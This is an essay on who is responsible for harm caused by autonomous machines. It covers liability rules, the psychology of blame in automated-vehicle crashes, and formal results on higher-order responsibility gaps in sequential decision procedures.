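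Manuel Vargas, in *Building Better Beings* (2013), uses effects to justify the practice of blame as a whole, not single acts of blaming. He also narrows the relevant effects to whether the practice, over time, helps people recognise moral considerations and act on them, which he describes as cultivating a kind of agency. Within the practice, people judge individuals by its own norms. They ask whether a worker, for example, could have recognised and responded to the relevant reasons in those circumstances, and whether the worker ignored them. They do not ask how useful a prosecution would be. Similarly, a football referee awards a penalty because there was a foul, even if the league adopted the penalty rule to make matches better.

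Vargas distinguishes the object level, where people apply a rule, from the meta-level, where they justify having it. A rule can assign responsibility solely on the basis of past conduct and still be justified by its future effects. The worry about the innocent worker then returns at the meta-level, because a practice that sometimes blames people who did nothing wrong might turn out to cultivate agency best. Vargas can answer that blaming people for what they could not have noticed does not teach anyone to notice reasons. That is plausible, but it is a psychological claim, and it might hold for neighbours but not for a firm that responds only to publicity.

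### Strict liability and negligence compared by cost

Steven Shavell's "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980) makes the appeal to effects precise for accident law. In his model, the best rule is the one that makes total benefits, minus the costs of care and of accidents, as large as possible. A party that might cause harm decides both how careful to be and how much of the activity to carry out. For one run of an autonomous ship, let *b* be the benefit to the operator, *x* the amount it spends on care, and *h*(*x*) the expected harm to others. The best level of care, *x**, makes *x* + *h*(*x*) as small as possible, and the run is worth making only if

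*b* > *x** + *h*(*x**)

Suppose the expected harm from a run is 10 without care, and that care costs 3 and cuts the expected harm to 5. Taking care is better, because 3 + 5 = 8 is less than 10. A run worth 6 should not take place even with care, because its full cost is 8.

Under strict liability, the operator bears the full cost, so it takes care. It then drops the run because the benefit is 6 and the total cost is 8. Shavell sets the care that negligence requires at the best level. Under that rule, taking care costs the operator 3 and frees it from liability, while skipping it would cost 10 in expected damages. The operator therefore takes care and goes ahead with the run, since the benefit of 6 exceeds its cost of 3.

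| Rule | Operator's cost with care | Operator's cost without care | Expected loss left with victims | Run worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 8 | 10 | 0 | dropped |
| Negligence | 3 | 10 | 5 | goes ahead |

Both rules lead the operator to take the same precautions, but they differ in how many runs the operator makes. Suppose an operator is considering four runs worth 12, 9, 6 and 4. Under strict liability, the operator makes only the first two, for a net gain of 4 + 1 = 5. Under negligence, the operator makes all four, and because the last two lose 2 and 4, the total falls to −1. A court could in principle prevent this by treating a run with a net loss as negligent in itself, but it would have to know what each run was worth to the operator, and courts mostly consider how carefully someone did something rather than how often they should have done it.

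The comparison changes when victims can also take care. Suppose the crews of other vessels can spend 1 on better tracking equipment, which cuts the expected harm from 5 to 1 if the operator is careful but makes no difference if the operator is careless. When both sides take care, the full cost of a run is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so a run worth 6 is now worth making.

Under plain strict liability, the crews get full compensation for any harm, so they have no financial reason to buy the equipment. Expected harm stays at 5, the operator faces a cost of 8, and a worthwhile run does not happen. Under negligence, the crews bear the harm that remains after the operator has taken care, so they buy the equipment and the run goes ahead. Strict liability can produce the same result if it includes a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to victims who were careless.

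| Rule | What the crews do | Operator's cost | Run worth 6 (full cost with care on both sides: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | skip the equipment | 8 | dropped |
| Negligence | buy the equipment | 3 | goes ahead |
| Strict liability with the defence | buy the equipment | 4 | goes ahead |

Victims also choose how much to expose themselves, and Shavell found that no standard liability rule leads both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. Under strict liability with the defence, a careful fishing boat recovers its losses in full, so its owner has too little reason to avoid the shipping lane. Under negligence, the owner bears the losses from accidents that happen despite the ship operator's due care, and so takes them into account, but the operator does not and makes too many runs. Which rule is better depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. For crewless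 ships in a lane that other vessels cannot avoid, this favours strict liability. The case is weaker if the other boats could easily fish elsewhere.

The model assumes that courts can tell how careful someone was and that the operator can pay. A firm with few assets may ignore losses larger than it can cover. The model also assumes that the victims are strangers to the operator. Customers who know that a service is dangerous will pay less for it, so the firm has to take account of the harm even under a negligence rule.

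Shavell's later paper, *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), proposes a form of strict liability with damages paid to the state. In the two-vehicle crash, each side could then face the full loss of 1, as it does under marginal contribution, without the victim collecting twice.

The model has no term for wrongdoing. The operator who drops the run worth 6 and the operator who makes it are equally careful, and neither has to be morally better. Someone who thinks liability should depend on what people deserve will see this as an omission. An economist can answer that damages are a price for imposing risk, which an operator can owe without having done anything wrong. That answer is reasonable for compensation, but it doesn't justify blaming or punishing the careful operator, whose conduct blame could not improve.

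### Several principles at once

David Miller (2001), in *Distributing Responsibilities*, doubts that any single principle is enough to assign remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right. He thinks it intolerable to leave people in a desperate condition when somebody could help, so a theory has to identify someone who must help. He considers four promising principles and finds each inadequate alone.

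Under a causal principle, whoever brought the situation about should fix it, but that party may have acted innocently or may no longer exist. A principle of moral responsibility gives the task to whoever is to blame, but the culprit may be unable to help. Under a principle of capacity, whoever can help best should do so, as when the strongest swimmer on a beach should rescue someone who is drowning. But this ignores how the others came to be less able, and it puts the burden on the same capable people every time. A principle of community gives the task to those with ties to the victims, such as family or fellow citizens, so it assigns the task to no one when the victims are strangers to everyone able to act.

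Miller keeps all four as ways a party can be connected to the people who need help. If only one party has any connection, that party must act. If several do, the strength of each connection matters, but he offers no formula for comparing strong connections of different kinds. His later book, *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), adds having benefited from the situation and a further kind of responsibility for the outcomes of one's choices.

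The fuel spill from the crewless ship shows how context can determine how much each moral ground counts. On the first night, a salvage firm with a vessel nearby may have the strongest obligation to contain the oil, though it had nothing to do with the collision. Months later, when the question is who pays for the clean-up, the shipowner's neglect of the cameras matters a great deal and the salvage firm's capacity hardly at all. The conflict between capacity and fault mostly disappears when the question of who should act now is separated from the question of who should pay in the end.

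Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that under Miller's theory, which concerns states, a state that caused another's deprivation and is morally responsible for it may end up with no remedial responsibility. Miller can reply that the theory's purpose is to get help to people, and that a state that escapes this obligation can still deserve blame and owe money to whoever stepped in. That reply depends on someone collecting the money, and Brooks adds that no international mechanism exists to make states do their part. This is less of a problem for shipping firms, which face courts and insurers.

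The lack of a formula is a deeper problem for anyone choosing between rules. Two investigators can agree on every connection in the case, weigh them differently, and both claim to be following Miller. He argues in defence that moral life is like this, and that a single principle would be more precise but would give absurd answers in some cases. The theory still helps, because both investigators have to state which connections they found. A third person can then see that they agree about the cameras and disagree about how much weight to give fault relative to capacity. Miller leaves that weighting to judgement, even though it is often the whole dispute.

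### Choosing the concept by its job

Köhler and Johannes Himmelreich approach the choice through the concept of responsibility. Philosophers who think that nobody is responsible for some harms caused by AI usually assume that responsibility requires a demanding kind of control. Others require less and conclude that someone is responsible. Himmelreich and Köhler think that much of this disagreement is about what "responsible" means. The ordinary concept is vague enough to allow several precise versions, and finding out which one people use now would not show which one they ought to use. Himmelreich and Köhler propose to choose a version by conceptual engineering, which means assessing and improving concepts according to what people need them for.

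They list six practical functions of the concept of responsibility, without claiming that the list is complete. They then take a version of the concept that can leave nobody responsible for a harm, and look for another that avoids this result and performs the functions at least as well. Their example of the first is the requirement of strong control that Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow use. Their example of the second comes from Sven Nyholm, who holds people responsible for what a robot does because they start, supervise and manage their collaboration with it, much as a parent supervises a small child.

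| Function | What people use the concept for | Why supervision might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | evaluating a person by their conduct | people also judge one another by habits and careless omissions |
| Answerability | finding who owes an explanation | parents answer for small children they do not fully control |
| Communication and education | expressing moral norms and teaching them | a supervisor can pass the lesson on by retraining the system |
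| Desert | finding what treatment is just | someone may deserve blame for harm done by a partner they did not control |
| Incentive | encouraging or discouraging conduct | the user has great influence over the system |
| Compensation | finding who pays for damage | in some countries a tree's owner pays when it falls on a neighbour's car |

Assigning responsibility by supervision is easier to justify for answerability and compensation, which don't depend on control, than for desert. Himmelreich and Köhler describe an adult who starts a bank robbery with a child and stays in the background while the child badly hurts a bystander. They also imagine someone pressing a button that does nothing except create a small chance of killing a person. Both people deserve blame, although neither had strong control. But both did something plainly wrong at the start, while a care home that introduces a well-tested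 lifting robot has not. The examples show that desert does not always require strong control, but they leave open whether careful supervision is enough.

Himmelreich and Köhler's second answer is that the concept of desert may also need re-engineering. This makes their proposal more consistent but less persuasive, because if we can change desert whenever it conflicts with the preferred version of responsibility, we can no longer use it to test that version. Someone who accepts Strawson's or Wallace's view will say that a careful operator can still complain of unfair blame after other people have revised the word "deserve".

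The incentive argument holds only if the party held responsible can respond to the incentive, and often it cannot. A firm that trains its own robots can respond to blame by retraining them, but a nurse using a triage tool or a passenger in a self-driving car cannot retrain the system. In those cases, the incentive should fall on the developer or on whoever decides how often to use the system, as it would under Shavell's model.

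Another objection to the whole method comes from *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, where Van de Poel argues that generic concepts have no well-delineated function, which makes designing them problematic. Responsibility may be such a concept, as its list of six functions suggests, and if so, no single version of it is likely to serve every function best. One could respond by using separate versions, with supervision for answerability, a stricter version for blame and a looser one for compensation. This would be close to Miller's pluralism, with functions in place of principles. It would also abandon the original question of which single conception is correct, though that may not matter much.

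Himmelreich and Köhler assume that it is bad for nobody to be responsible, which other philosophers dispute. They assume this partly because most people feel someone should answer for harm caused by AI. But they don't accept that a version of the concept of responsibility is better because it matches how people already think. These positions are compatible if public feeling is one consideration among several, but then it matters how reliable that feeling is.

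### Whom people blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested how people assign blame in invented crashes where a car kills a pedestrian. A primary driver drives the car, and a secondary driver monitors and should step in after an error. Either can be a human or a machine. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver errs. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver is heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both err.

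In five studies run in the United States between 2016 and 2019, participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how far each had caused the death. For the machine driver, they rated either the car or the company that made it. When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver far more, by about 64 points in the first study, with no reliable difference between humans and machines. When both erred, participants blamed the human more in every study.

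| Study | What participants read | People in the analysis | Extra rating for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short descriptions, all four pairings of human and machine | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | short descriptions, human and machine sharing control | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | the same pairings, with a choice between killing one and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 | a realistic news article | 375 | 10.7 |
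| 5 | a news article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The difference arose mainly because people judged the machine less harshly when a human was involved. In the first study, machines averaged 68 when they filled both driving roles. When a machine made the same error while sharing the driving with a human, it averaged 57.2 as primary driver and 53.4 as secondary driver.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers and that federal safety rules may be necessary. The direction of the effect is consistent, and 33 of the 40 demographic subgroups in the last study showed it, but its size is much less certain. The first four studies recruited people from an online work platform, and the difference shrank from 10.7 points to 2.6 when a representative sample read the same kind of news article. A 2.6-point gap in ratings that averaged above 65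 is a weak basis for predicting what juries will do after days of evidence and instructions.

There appears to be no direct replication of these experiments from 2025 or 2026, and related work from those years is mixed. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever one had violated a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine, and blaming either one more meant blaming the other less. These results may differ from Awad's because the machines here acted independently, whereas Awad's drivers supervised each other.

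The bias can reverse when people compare a human driver with a machine driver and the two do not share a car. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated two earlier experiments from the United States and China with language models as respondents. GPT-4's responses, like those of the earlier human participants, assigned more blame to machine drivers than to human drivers for identical harm, while GPT-3.5's did not. Responses from both people and models showed the same asymmetry for a newly written crash.

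### Whether public judgement is evidence

A change from shared to sole control can reverse whether the human or the machine gets more blame, so these results don't support a general claim that the public is too hard on either. A rule justified only by its match with public judgement would have to reverse whenever that judgement did.

Some findings look like errors by the participants' own standards. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports a similar result from two experiments with 780 people, who read about a patient who died because a medical triage tool wrongly gave them low priority. The second experiment varied whether the tool met two conditions for meaningful human control. It had to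 respond reliably to the reasons the people involved would treat as decisive, and its behaviour had to be traceable to at least one person who understood its abilities and limits. Failing these conditions changed how responsible participants thought the IT staff and the hospital board were, but made no detectable difference to how responsible they thought the nurse was. Anyone who thinks a person deserves less blame when working with a badly designed tool has to either treat the participants' view of the nurse as a mistake or explain what it reflects.

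Other results suggest that people do respond to morally relevant facts. In Meier's study, participants' judgments of responsibility depended on norm violations. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews research in which people assigned less responsibility to humans as automation increased, partly because they saw the humans as having less control.

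How much people's judgements of blame matter depends on the moral standard. For Strawson, the standard comes from reactive attitudes, so a stable and widespread pattern of blame counts for something. It counts for less if people would withdraw the blame after noticing an excuse they already accept. Miller needs shared judgement even more because he has no formula for weighing considerations against each other. His view is therefore the most vulnerable to judgements that change with the wording of a story.

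Smart, Vargas and Shavell treat public blame mainly as a fact about how people will behave. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that if a regime assigns responsibility in ways people find unintuitive, they may see it as arbitrary or unfair and comply with it less. That gives lawmakers a reason to consider public judgement even where it is mistaken, though they could respond by keeping the rule and explaining it better. There is also an opposite danger, as Awad and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the machine to take the blame might stop correcting its errors.

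*Goodness behind a wheel* reports that some researchers on vehicle ethics favour a "hybrid" method that combines lay intuitions with expert judgement. This method helps only if it includes a way to decide which should prevail when the two conflict. One reasonable test is whether people keep their verdict after learning what the driver could see and do, and whether they give the same verdict when the human and machine swap roles. The experiments on shared control mostly recorded first reactions to short texts, so they cannot show which verdicts would pass this test. They also asked about blame and causation rather than compensation. Someone who thinks the human driver more blameworthy may still want the manufacturer to pay, so the ratings are weak evidence about whether strict liability or negligence should govern compensation.

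## Gaps in responsibility and who answers for them

The crash of the two self-driving vehicles left a responsibility gap because nobody was counterfactually responsible for it. Some philosophers think the prospect of such gaps is a reason not to use certain machines, while others doubt that there is a problem. They are partly talking about different things, since *Higher-Order Responsibility* finds three uses of "responsibility gap" in the literature.

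Writers on AI ethics mostly use the term "responsibility gap" for cases involving machines that are not moral agents. The collision-avoidance system on the crewless ship failed to turn the ship, but it cannot be blamed, and if every human involved had taken proper care, nobody else would seem to deserve blame either.

In work on groups, the term refers to outcomes for which a group is responsible but none of its members is. Suppose a three-member hiring committee votes separately on whether a candidate is good at research, teaching and administration, and invites her if she wins a majority on all three. Each member thinks she fails on a different count, so she gets two votes out of three on each, and the committee invites her although every member thinks it should not. Philip Pettit argued that no individual is responsible for a decision like this. One reply is that each member could see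 how the votes would combine and could have voted no on everything.

In the study of decision procedures, a gap is an outcome that no individual could have prevented, regardless of who the parties are. By this definition, the vehicles' crash would be a gap even if competent adults were driving, and the two drivers would hardly count as a group.

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. Letting one vehicle detect the other's move closes the gap in their procedure, but it does not make either vehicle a moral agent. Treating the hiring committee as a legal person gives a complainant someone to sue, but the same remedy is not available for two strangers on a road, because they do not form a group that could be treated that way.

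### Three factories on a river

The mathematical work is about procedures. In the main example from *Higher-Order Responsibility*, three factories have each stored 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in the river. Factories A, B and C decide in that order whether to dump their stock, each knowing what the earlier ones did. If 1 means dumping and 0 means not dumping, there are eight possible combinations (A, B, C), and the fish survive only in (0, 0, 0).

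Start with the seven combinations in which the fish die. In (0, 0, 1), C could have saved them by holding back, so C is counterfactually responsible. In the other six, nobody is. A could never guarantee the fish's survival, because B or C might still dump. B could not guarantee it either, because of C, and once A or B has dumped, C can do nothing. These six combinations are the first-order gap:

*G*₁ = { (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) }

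One can now ask whether anybody could have prevented the gap, as opposed to the deaths. In (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), B could have. If B had held back after A did, either the fish would have lived or C would have killed them and been responsible. B is therefore *second-order responsible*. When A dumps, B and C can no longer avoid the gap. A could not have guaranteed avoiding it either, since B might have dumped after A held back. The four combinations in which A dumps form the second-order gap:

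*G*₂ = { (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) }

A could have avoided *G*₂ by not dumping, because every combination in *G*₂ begins with A dumping. So A is third-order responsible in all four cases, and the third-order gap is empty.

| What the factories did | Combinations | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dumped | 4 | A | third |
| A held back, B dumped | 2 | B | second |
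| A and B held back, C dumped | 1 | C | first |
| all held back | 1 | nobody, as the fish lived | |

In this example, the method always assigns responsibility to the first factory to dump. If all three dump, it assigns none to B or C at any order, although each released enough to kill the fish on its own. By Chockler and Halpern's causal measure, each factory would have a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because its dumping would make the difference only if the other two had not dumped.

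The paper illustrates the same structure with an everyday example, conference reviewing. If a reviewer is assigned a submission and does not review it, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned the submission, there is a gap, and the chair who should have assigned it is second-order responsible. If the chair is ill and has no replacement, there is a second-order gap.

### The recursive formula

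The same two steps repeat at every order. Let *γ* be the constraint that the agents ought to satisfy, here that no factory dumps, and let *v*(*i*) stand for the choices open to agent *i*. Written a little more compactly than in the paper, the definitions are:

*G*(0) = ¬*γ*

*R*(*i*, *d*) = *G*(*d* − 1) ∧ ∃*v*(*i*) ∀*v*(*i* + 1) … ∀*v*(*n*) ¬*G*(*d* − 1)

*G*(*d*) = *G*(*d* − 1) ∧ ¬*R*(1, *d*) ∧ … ∧ ¬*R*(*n*, *d*)

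The middle line defines responsibility of order *d*. The first *G*(*d* − 1) means that what the agents did falls in the previous gap. The rest means that, given the earlier agents' choices, agent *i* had a choice that would have kept the agents out of that gap whatever the later agents did. The last line removes from the gap every case in which some agent meets that condition.

The number of orders needed depends on the details of the case. If A has 20 kg but B and C have only 10 kg each, B and C can kill the fish only if both dump. When they do and A does not, each could have saved the fish, so both are responsible at first order. The first-order gap therefore contains only the cases in which A dumps. A could have avoided that gap by not dumping, so the second-order gap is already empty.

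### Why the gaps run out

*Higher-Order Responsibility* considers *n* agents who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing the earlier choices. It proves that if some combination of their actions satisfies the constraint, no responsibility gap remains at order *n*.

To see why, pick any combination of actions that avoids the harm and call it the plan. If harm occurs, some agent was the first to depart from the plan. If that was the last agent to act, everyone before had kept to the plan, so the last agent could have prevented the harm by keeping to it too and is responsible at first order.

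Suppose the second-to-last agent was the first to depart from the plan. If it had kept to the plan, the final agent would either have completed the plan or caused the harm and been responsible for it. Either way there would have been no first-order gap, so if there is one, the agent who departed is second-order responsible for it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent in turn, up to order *n* for the first agent. In the factory case the plan is that nobody dumps, so C, B and A are responsible at orders one, two and three, respectively.

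The proviso is necessary because if the fish will die whatever anyone does, nobody can avoid any of the gaps. Knowledge of the earlier choices is also necessary. In the vehicles' crash, neither driver could guarantee avoiding the collision, so the first-order gap contains every possible collision. Neither could guarantee avoiding that gap either, so the second-order gap is the same, and so is every higher-order gap. Moving to higher orders therefore doesn't help unless one driver can see what the other is doing. On real roads, give-way signs and priority rules arrange this by having one driver act after seeing what the other does.

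*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, by Qi Shi, had already proved a weaker bound for general game trees, in which the same agent may act several times. If the harm is avoidable, the gap is empty from order *N* − 1, where *N* is the number of possible endings. This is because at most *N* − 1 endings are harmful, and each new order removes at least one ending from the gap. For *n* agents with two options each, there are 2ⁿ endings, so Shi's bound is 7 for three factories and 1,023 for ten, compared with 3 and 10.

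*Higher-Order Responsibility* attributes the difference to its agents acting only once. But the argument from the plan seems to work on Shi's trees too, if one counts moves instead of agents. The gap would then be empty at an order equal to the number of moves needed to reach some safe ending, no matter how often any agent moved. This extends the published proof and is not itself a published theorem.

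### The clemency case

Shi's example is the real case of Barry Beach, who was sentenced in Montana in 1984 to 100 years for murder. By 2014 the case against him had become controversial, and his attorney petitioned for clemency. The governor could grant it only if the state's parole board recommended it. The governor was in favour, but the board had made clear that it would refuse. The legislature then considered a bill that would let the governor decide alone.

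Suppose the legislature rejects the bill and the board refuses clemency. Nobody is then counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison. The board could not have guaranteed his release, because the governor might still have said no. The legislature could not have guaranteed it either, and the governor never got to decide.

Shi also uses a second form of responsibility, for *seeing to* an outcome. An agent has it only if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and took the step that settled the matter. The board took the last step, but the gap remains because the board could not guarantee from the start that Beach would stay in prison. The legislature might have removed its veto. The legislature and the board are both responsible for the gap, since the governor would have been answerable for whatever followed if the legislature had passed the bill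 or the board had made a recommendation.

Without the bill, the board would have been responsible for seeing to it that Beach stayed in prison, even though its refusal would have been the same act with the same effect. It is odd that the board should stop being responsible because a legislature considered a bill and rejected it. The gap could show a fault in Montana's procedure, but it could equally show that Shi's definition is too strict. In fact, the Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

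Shi reads the orders as levels of management. A first-order gap often shows that managers did not assign tasks in an accountable way, and a second-order gap often shows that the leadership gave them no way to do so. This reading is useful, but it also shows that what someone is responsible for changes from one order to the next. If C had dumped, B could not have saved the fish by holding back, but only ensured that someone answered for their deaths. *Higher-Order Responsibility* still describes B as second-order responsible "for the death of the fish". Failing to ensure that someone was responsible is a poor basis for making B pay for the fish.

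### What it takes to check a procedure

A designer might want to know in advance whether a procedure can leave a gap of order *d*. *Higher-Order Responsibility* proves that this problem is complete for the class Π(2*d* + 1), which means that it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. The number in parentheses counts the stages in a question that starts with "for all" and then alternates between "there is" and "for all". A Π(1) question asks whether something holds for all *x*, a Π(2) question whether for all *x* there is a suitable *y*, and a Π(3) question whether for all *x* there is a *y* that works for all *z*.

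With *d* = 1, the designer has to check that for all harmful combinations of actions, there is an agent with an alternative that would have avoided the harm for all later actions, which is a Π(3) question. Each further order nests another "there is an alternative that works for all later actions" inside the previous one, adding two levels. Computer scientists expect no fast method that works for every problem of this kind, and the difficulty rises with *d*. Once *d* reaches the number of agents, however, the theorem above means that the designer only has to check that the constraint can be satisfied.

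The result assumes that a compact formula describes the procedure. Twenty agents with two options each have over a million possible combinations, so listing them all quickly becomes impractical as agents are added. If the full tree is small enough to write down, Shi's method takes time proportional to the size of the tree multiplied by the length of the formula. An investigator's question is also easier than a designer's, because it concerns what one agent could have done in one accident. The theorem should therefore concern people who design large systems of interacting software agents, but it doesn't prevent an investigator from working out who answers for a collision between two ships.

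### Responsibility as a group

The main alternative to moving to higher orders of responsibility is to hold a group responsible. Suppose factory A holds back and factories B and C both dump. Neither B nor C alone could have guaranteed that the fish would live, but together they could have. The usual approach is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, which here is B and C. All three factories together could also have prevented it, but A's participation wasn't needed.

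*Higher-Order Responsibility* objects that group responsibility lets B and C blame each other, and prefers its own answer, which names only B. That answer is clearer but not obviously fairer, because C also dumped 20 kg and isn't held responsible. Once a factory upstream has dumped, every factory downstream knows it can dump too without being held responsible for the fish. Group responsibility at least includes C.

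It does so by assuming that B and C could have acted together. Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, distinguishes diffuse, teleological and agential collectives, which are roughly loose collections of people, groups with a shared goal, and groups that can decide as one. She also separates causal, moral and prospective responsibility, and considers which collectives can bear each kind. B and C share only a river, so they are at most a diffuse collective. The formal definition still holds them responsible as a group because a joint strategy existed, even if they had no means of agreeing on it. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure handles this better because it makes a group's blame depend on how hard it would have been to coordinate.

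### Gaps, diffusion and dictators

Closing a gap can also create the opposite problem, diffusion, in which several agents are responsible at once. Jiang and Naumov illustrate this with a salsa team. Ann, Bob and Charles each own three costumes, one red, one white and one blue, and the rules require one woman and one man in matching colours at the opening ceremony. They choose separately and turn up in three different colours, so the judges disqualify the team. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap.

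If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, both men are responsible because either could have matched her. This order closes the gap but creates diffusion. If Bob and Charles choose before Ann, only she is responsible, because she could have matched either of them and neither could guarantee that she would. The order therefore determines who is responsible, and someone has to choose it. In other cases no order closes the gap. For example, a prisoner may need the support of both a board and a governor to receive clemency. If both refuse and he later turns out to be innocent, neither could have guaranteed his life, whichever went first.

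Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a procedure for diffusion is Π(2)-complete and checking it for gaps is Π(3)-complete. Checking for both is only Π(2)-complete, although one would expect it to be at least as hard as checking for gaps. In their proof, the first agent in the sequence who can guarantee safety is responsible for any harm that follows, so avoiding diffusion means that nobody after that agent can also be responsible. This is possible only if that agent's choice settles the outcome, whatever the later agents do. A designer can check this condition with less deeply nested questions than checking for gaps requires.

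This also shows that in a procedure with neither fault, every path that ends in harm must include a moment when one agent alone settles the outcome, and chooses harm when it could have ensured safety. Jiang and Naumov stress that there are still many such procedures and that not all of them are trivial.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* calls an agent a dictator at some point in a procedure if the agent can force either a yes or a no from there. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every path through it includes a point where some agent is a dictator, though different paths may have different dictators. The paper proves that when everyone can see the earlier choices, a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

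Its example is a dean who can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can force the result, so none is responsible for it. But the dean could have decided either way, so under this rule the dean remains responsible for whatever the committee does, even if the reason for delegating was to avoid answering for an unpopular decision.

The theorem is compatible with Jiang and Naumov's result, which counts many more procedures as gap-free, because the two use different standards. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* requires someone to be responsible for every outcome, whether it is yes or no, while Jiang and Naumov require this only for harmful outcomes. Suppose fish die only when two factories both dump. If both do, each factory could have prevented the deaths, so there is no gap in Jiang and Naumov's sense. If one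 dumps and the other holds back, the fish live, and neither factory could have guaranteed killing them. The stricter standard counts this as a gap, but it is irrelevant to an accident investigator.

The stricter standard can even be dangerous. American Minuteman II missiles launch only if the president authorises a launch and two officers, 12 feet apart, turn their keys at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch, because any of them could have stopped it. But nobody is responsible if the missiles stay in their silos during an attack, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch. Closing that gap would mean giving one person the power to launch alone, which the two keys are meant to prevent.

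*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) starts from the other fault, diffusion, and also arrives at elected dictatorships. It proves that they are the only mechanisms that avoid diffusion when agents act one after another, and that with two agents the mechanism must be a plain dictatorship. A majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without any dictator. But the dean's committee shows the drawback, since no voter could have forced the result and so no voter answers for it.

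The oldest result of this kind, from Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), uses a less demanding idea of responsibility. A person is responsible for a feature of the outcome if their action helped to cause it and an alternative would have been less likely to do so, even if they could not have prevented it for certain. The paper shows that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can rule out gaps only if it allows responsibility to *fragment*, so that different people answer for different features of the outcome.

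In one example, an economics department is choosing between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped bring about the hiring of a social choice theorist, which a vote for Charlie would have made less likely, but did what they could to avoid the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for his field. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

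Even this weaker standard leaves gaps when nobody can tell which action is safer. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who forget to say where they are meeting, each go to either a station or a café, and miss each other. Neither friend had an option that was more likely to succeed. This is the same problem as the two vehicles, so relaxing the demand for a guarantee does not remove it.

A designer who accepts their result has to put up with gaps, fragmentation or a dictator. For an accident like the crewless ship's, fragmentation seems easiest to accept. The shipowner answers for the dirty cameras and the manufacturer for the limits of the classifier, and it would be strange to insist that each answer for both. A dictator is the most tempting choice because one is easy to add. A firm can give a human operator an override and then say that someone was always in charge. In the mathematics,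 the operator has an action that guarantees safety whether they had a minute or half a second to use it, so closing a gap this way turns it into a moral crumple zone.

### When the agent who acted is a machine

All these theorems assume that every agent can bear responsibility. Matthias's problem arises when a machine cannot bear blame and the humans neither controlled it nor foresaw what it would do. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) presents his argument as a choice. Society can either ban machines whose behaviour neither makers nor operators can predict, or accept responsibility gaps that its existing practices cannot deal with.

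This kind of gap arises in the factory case if C's valve is run by a learning controller that cannot be responsible for anything. A and B hold back, and the controller dumps. C was the only party responsible at first order, so removing it leaves nobody responsible. A and B could not have stopped the controller, so they could not have avoided the gap either, and it stays open at every order.

The gap closes only when the model includes whoever installed the controller. Suppose an installer decides before A acts whether to install the controller, and without it C dumps nothing. If A and B hold back and the controller kills the fish, the installer is third-order responsible. Leaving the controller out would not have guaranteed the fish's survival, because A or B might have dumped. But it would have left only agents who can be responsible, and the earlier argument applies to them. This extension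 of the model fits Shi's remark that higher orders matter when those who act directly are not proper subjects of responsibility, as with young children and their guardians or autonomous agents and their designers.

Matthias would not accept this as a solution. The installer is responsible only in the sense that they had another option. If nobody could have predicted what the controller would do, an installer who tested it carefully can still say they do not deserve blame, and the formula cannot represent that reply.

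### Whether a gap needs closing

Several philosophers try to close the gap by other means, and Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke criticise most of them. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose that people who deploy a machine knowing it may go wrong take on responsibility in advance. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that a traveller who knows planes sometimes crash is not responsible for dying in one. That comparison is weak because the traveller suffers the harm himself, while someone who deploys a machine puts other people at risk.

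Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that if a machine's risk is low enough for society to tolerate, the remaining harms are accidents for which nobody is responsible. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average still has to answer for a moral wrong. But this assumes that someone has done wrong, which is the point in dispute.

Their own proposal begins with the right to act freely. Anyone who has this right must respect the same right in others and may be blamed or punished for failing to. A machine can't respect rights or be blamed or punished, so it doesn't have this right and acts on one that its user lends it. If the machine then violates someone's rights, the user is responsible. Because this was settled before the machine acted, there is no gap in responsibility. They add that users who are responsible for their machines will push companies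 to make safer ones.

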